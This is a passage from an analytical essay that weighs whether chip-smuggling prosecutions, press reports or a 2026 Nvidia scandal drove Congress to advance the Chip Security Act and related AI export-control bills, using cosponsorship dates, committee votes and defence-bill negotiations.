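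The arrests of Geng and Yang may have won over some of the 17 members who signed that summer, but those members also had other reasons to sign. The Financial Times had published its smuggling report in July, the AI Action Plan had just come out, and the sponsors had drafted a softer bill. Huizenga was also preparing to offer the bill as an amendment to the defence bill. Five members signed on 22 August, a week before the date on that amendment. Sponsors often collect names and file them together, so the date of a signature does not show when or why a member decided to sign.

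The timing of the Senate cosponsorships fits better with the idea that the prosecutions won support. The bill took ten months to attract ten Senate cosponsors, then gained 11 more in the three months after prosecutors unsealed the Supermicro indictment. The 11 included Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, who joined on 15 June. The Senate also passed the whistleblower bill in May, so senators were evidently paying attention to smuggling that spring.

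Even so, no senator signed on to the bill in the first 25 days after the indictment became public. Six of the 11 signed on in June, shortly before Huizenga offered the bill's text for the next defence bill. Only two House members signed on after the indictment became public. But House members had less reason to sign on once their committee had passed the bill, so the difference between the chambers does not rule out an effect from the indictment.

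Senator Warren joined Senator Cotton's bill on 12 February 2026, five weeks before the Supermicro case. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Joins Cotton on Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced AI Chips*, she called the bill a "commonsense fix" for chip smuggling but did not name any case.

Cosponsorship is a rough measure of support. Thirty-six members are about 8% of the House, and many others might vote for a bill they have not cosponsored.

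### The 42–0 vote in March 2026

The strongest evidence that a prosecution moved Congress is how quickly members acted after prosecutors unsealed the Supermicro indictment on 19 March 2026. Cotton and Huizenga wrote to the Commerce Secretary the next day, and on 26 March the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none. ZDNet Korea called the indictment the decisive trigger.

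Supporters linked the prosecutions to their case for location verification. *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick* (2026), from Tom Cotton's office, said the two sponsors were writing "in light of the recent indictments". *UNANIMOUS*, the announcement of the committee vote from Bill Huizenga's office, cited the Supermicro charges and the Florida case, and repeated the mistake that the Florida defendants were three Chinese nationals. Asianet Newsable reports that the House China committee cited the same two cases.

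But the committee had planned the vote before the indictment. On 3 March FDD Action told supporters that the committee would take up the bill at its next meeting. That was two weeks before the grand jury indicted Liaw, Chang and Sun, and 16 days before the indictment became public.

FDD Action published an updated appeal on 25 March, the day before the vote. It repeated its earlier reasons word for word, relying on press reports instead of prosecutions. The group may have reused its old text. Still, while trying to win votes that week, it did not feel it had to mention a $2.5 billion case that was in the news.

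The wide margin can also be explained without the indictment. In January the same committee had voted 42–2 for the AI Overwatch Act, according to Kasanmascheff. That bill would have given Congress 30 days to block certain licensed sales of chips to China, and it was much more controversial among Republicans. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post accusing it of limiting Trump's authority, and the activist Laura Loomer urged lawmakers to "kill the bill" (Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026)). Since the committee backed that bill by such a margin, it would probably have passed one against smuggling without a new case.

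The session was also routine. The committee advanced at least 19 other measures, including ones on European nuclear energy and the display of the American flag on foreign aid.

The sponsors' press releases suggest that Huizenga used the prosecutions to update an argument he was already making. Both the May 2025 announcement and his 2026 release on the vote say, in nearly identical sentences, that the bill responds to reports of smuggling and that front companies keep moving American chips into restricted countries. The 2026 release adds the Supermicro and Florida cases.

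Members also gave reasons that had little to do with smuggling. Brian Mast of Florida, the committee's chairman, said the bill was about "winning the AI Arms Race" and mentioned the use of AI chips on the battlefields of Iran, Russia and Ukraine. Huizenga said the bill had benefited from the administration's technical help and industry's comments.

Huizenga's remark is evidence for another explanation, that members found a softer bill easier to support. By March the bill no longer required Nvidia to put trackers on its products. The Semiconductor Industry Association still attacked the tracking requirements that month, but no committee member voted against the bill.

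The Supermicro case did prompt some existing supporters of the Chip Security Act to ask for more. Cotton and Huizenga urged Commerce to start applying parts of the bill immediately. According to ZDNet Korea, Warren and other senators asked Commerce to suspend export licences for Nvidia AI chips and servers going to China and Southeast Asia. Warren had already cosponsored the bill, so the case seems to have strengthened her demands without changing her position on it.

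Earlier cases may have helped get the bill on the committee's agenda. The Florida and Texas cases had been public for about three months when FDD Action made its first appeal on 3 March. But Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China had been public for about as long, and the Reuters report on DeepSeek had appeared on 23 February.

### December 2025 and the first attempt at a defence bill

Congress had an earlier chance to act on the prosecutions. The Justice Department announced the Florida case on 20 November 2025 and the Texas case on 8 December, while lawmakers were finishing that year's defence bill. Each chamber passes its own version, and negotiators then write a common text for both to approve. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades, so members try to attach measures that might never get a vote on their own.

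Huizenga had tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the House defence bill with an amendment dated 29 August 2025, a few weeks after the first arrests. The House could vote only on amendments listed in the Rules Committee's report of 9 September (House Rules Committee's *Providing for Consideration of the Bill (H.R. 3838)* (2025)). The next day the House passed the bill by 231 votes to 196 without the Act, according to Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025). It is not clear whether the Rules Committee rejected Huizenga's amendment or he withdrew it.

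Negotiators could still have added the Chip Security Act to the defence bill later, but they evidently did not. Trump signed the final defence bill on 18 December (Wilson, 2025, *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*), and three months later the House committee was still considering the act as a separate measure. The Florida case therefore did not get the act into that year's defence bill. The Texas case had almost no chance to, since negotiators planned to publish their text on 5 December, three days before prosecutors announced the case.

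The GAIN AI Act, a different chip measure by Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, came closer to becoming law. It would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling advanced chips to China and other countries under an arms embargo. The Senate passed it in October as part of the defence bill, by 77 votes to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Sacks had urged Senate Republicans to drop it (Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025)). By 3 December lawmakers had kept it out of the final text, and Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called this a massive win for Nvidia. Banks later said the company had spent $5 million lobbying against the bill, according to Eastland.

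The GAIN AI Act dealt with lawful sales, so its defeat is not a fair test of what the smuggling cases could achieve. The defeat does show that a chip measure could pass one chamber easily and still fail once Nvidia and the White House opposed it.

### The H200 decision

On 8 December, prosecutors in Houston announced that Hsu had pleaded guilty to smuggling H100s and H200s. The same day, Trump said he had told China's president, Xi Jinping, that he would allow Nvidia to sell H200s in China. The chips still needed the government's approval, which Trump later tied to a 25% fee, according to Newsmax.

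Trump's H200 decision drew attention away from smuggling. According to CyberScoop, eight Senate Democrats responded that the H200 was "vastly more capable than anything China can make", and cited DeepSeek's complaint that it lacked advanced American chips. They were objecting to sales the government would allow, which prosecutions could not stop. Only three members of Congress signed on to the Chip Security Act in the two weeks after the Texas announcement: Representatives Ben Cline and Greg Landsman on 16 December and Senator Josh Hawley on 17 December. Any of them could have been reacting to the H200 decision rather than the Texas announcement.

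Opponents of the sales turned to bills to restrict the sales directly. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* reported that China hawks planned to pursue stricter limits through the SAFE Act. In January, Mast defended the AI Overwatch Act against Sacks, saying that Sacks was free to recommend H200 sales to Trump but that Mast advised "the opposite".

Republicans who supported Trump's H200 sales could also support the Chip Security Act, because it was aimed at unlicensed sales. According to Huizenga's August 2025 amendment, better tracking might allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partner countries. The H200 decision may therefore have made the bill more useful to Republicans who wanted to look tough on China without opposing the president.

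### The Megaspeed affair

In June 2026 Huizenga offered a new version of the bill as an amendment to the following year's defence bill, but the House again passed its defence bill without comparable chip restrictions. The Korea Times reported that by early November the Senate's version contained the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, which would push allied countries to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

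By then a scandal at Nvidia had changed the politics of chip exports. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a former Nvidia customer in Singapore, for suspected smuggling, according to a New York Times investigation described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, after contact between Nvidia's lawyers and the agents. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. Prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed by early December 2026, and the company denies wrongdoing.

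On 29 October 2026 the New York Times published a story about Alice Huang, who had once been an executive at Megaspeed. According to the newspaper, American intelligence officials had judged her to be an asset of Chinese intelligence who was close to Jensen Huang. China's government called the allegation unfounded. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with her on 8 November and resigned on 12 November. He later told senators he did not believe she was a spy. Nvidia's board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back, but reinstated him on 23 November after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed its directors.

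Members of Congress used the affair to promote all three bills. The Korea Times reports that Senator Pete Ricketts cited Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed in support of the Match Act, and that Banks and Warren cited the scandal in support of the AI Overwatch Act. Foster wrote that it was "time to get it across the finish line" in a post about the Nvidia board's investigation of Huang. According to Kasanmascheff, Schumer cited Huang's reinstatement as a reason to act.

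Lui was arrested and Sun pleaded guilty in early October, but neither event appears among the reasons members gave in November, as reported by The Korea Times and Kasanmascheff. Members evidently found a scandal involving the head of Nvidia more useful than the first conviction in the largest smuggling case.

Concern about lawful sales, as well as the scandal, pushed the bills forward. Lau and colleagues report that on 19 November Mast released licensing records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, but the records gave critics of the administration a new reason to demand control over lawful sales.

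Democrats had won control of both chambers in the November elections. Their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, promised to work for the chip provisions, and the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, supported adding chip restrictions. Republicans who wanted a say in the wording had reason to settle it before January, when they would lose their majorities.

The White House opposed the GAIN AI Act in 2025, but in November 2026 it added provisions to the AI Overwatch Act, and administration officials gave technical advice on the Match Act. Trump endorsed neither of the two later bills. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said Trump wanted the military spending in the defence bill badly enough that he would have to sign almost anything attached to it.

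Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December. According to Eastland, he cleared the three bills shortly before opening the hearing at which Huang made his concession about smuggling, so the concession came too late to influence the clearance. Huang's closed interview with House members two days earlier could have mattered, since Mast accused him afterwards of "willful blindness" (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)). The defence bill still needed votes in both chambers and Trump's signature.

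### Which explanation fits best

Press investigations and the DeepSeek report best explain why the bill existed. Its sponsors cited them before there were any prosecutions, and FDD Action was still relying on press reports in March 2026.

The Nvidia scandal is the best explanation for the final push, but it may not explain how the bills got into the defence bill. The Korea Times wrote on 11 November that negotiations had gone on for months and that the Senate's version already contained all three bills. If senators had added them before 29 October, the scandal could only have helped them survive the negotiations. But on 23 November Kasanmascheff described the Senate's chip restrictions as a proposed amendment, which leaves some doubt about how settled they were.

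The prosecutions probably had their largest effect between those two stages, in the spring of 2026. The best evidence is the rise in Senate cosponsors after the Supermicro indictment. In the House, most of the signatures came before the larger cases, and the committee had planned its vote before the indictment. The cases gave supporters detailed, memorable examples. These may have kept the bill in the news and made it awkward to oppose, effects that a list of dates would barely show.

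Congressional leaders cleared the Chip Security Act together with the other two bills, which also suggests that the prosecutions were not decisive in December. The Match Act concerns chipmaking machines, and much of the AI Overwatch Act concerns sales that the government could otherwise license, so neither would do much to catch someone like Hsu. If the smuggling cases had been the main cause, the Chip Security Act should have advanced further than the other two. The three bills probably advanced for shared reasons, such as distrust of Nvidia and anger over sales to China.

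These causes are hard to separate completely. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation, so the Justice Department's work contributed to the scandal even without charges. Prosecutions give journalists court records to report on, and press reports can give investigators leads. Members' explanations are also weak evidence, because a politician who already supports a bill will naturally mention the latest indictment.

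Congressional offices probably hold better evidence. The sponsors' private counts of likely votes from before and after 19 March would show whether the Supermicro case changed anyone's mind. Emails between Senate staff could show whether the 11 senators who signed from April to June had agreed to do so before the indictment. Mast's office would know when and why he put the bill on the committee's agenda. The Senate's successive drafts of the defence bill would show whether the chip provisions were there before the New York Times wrote about Alice Huang.
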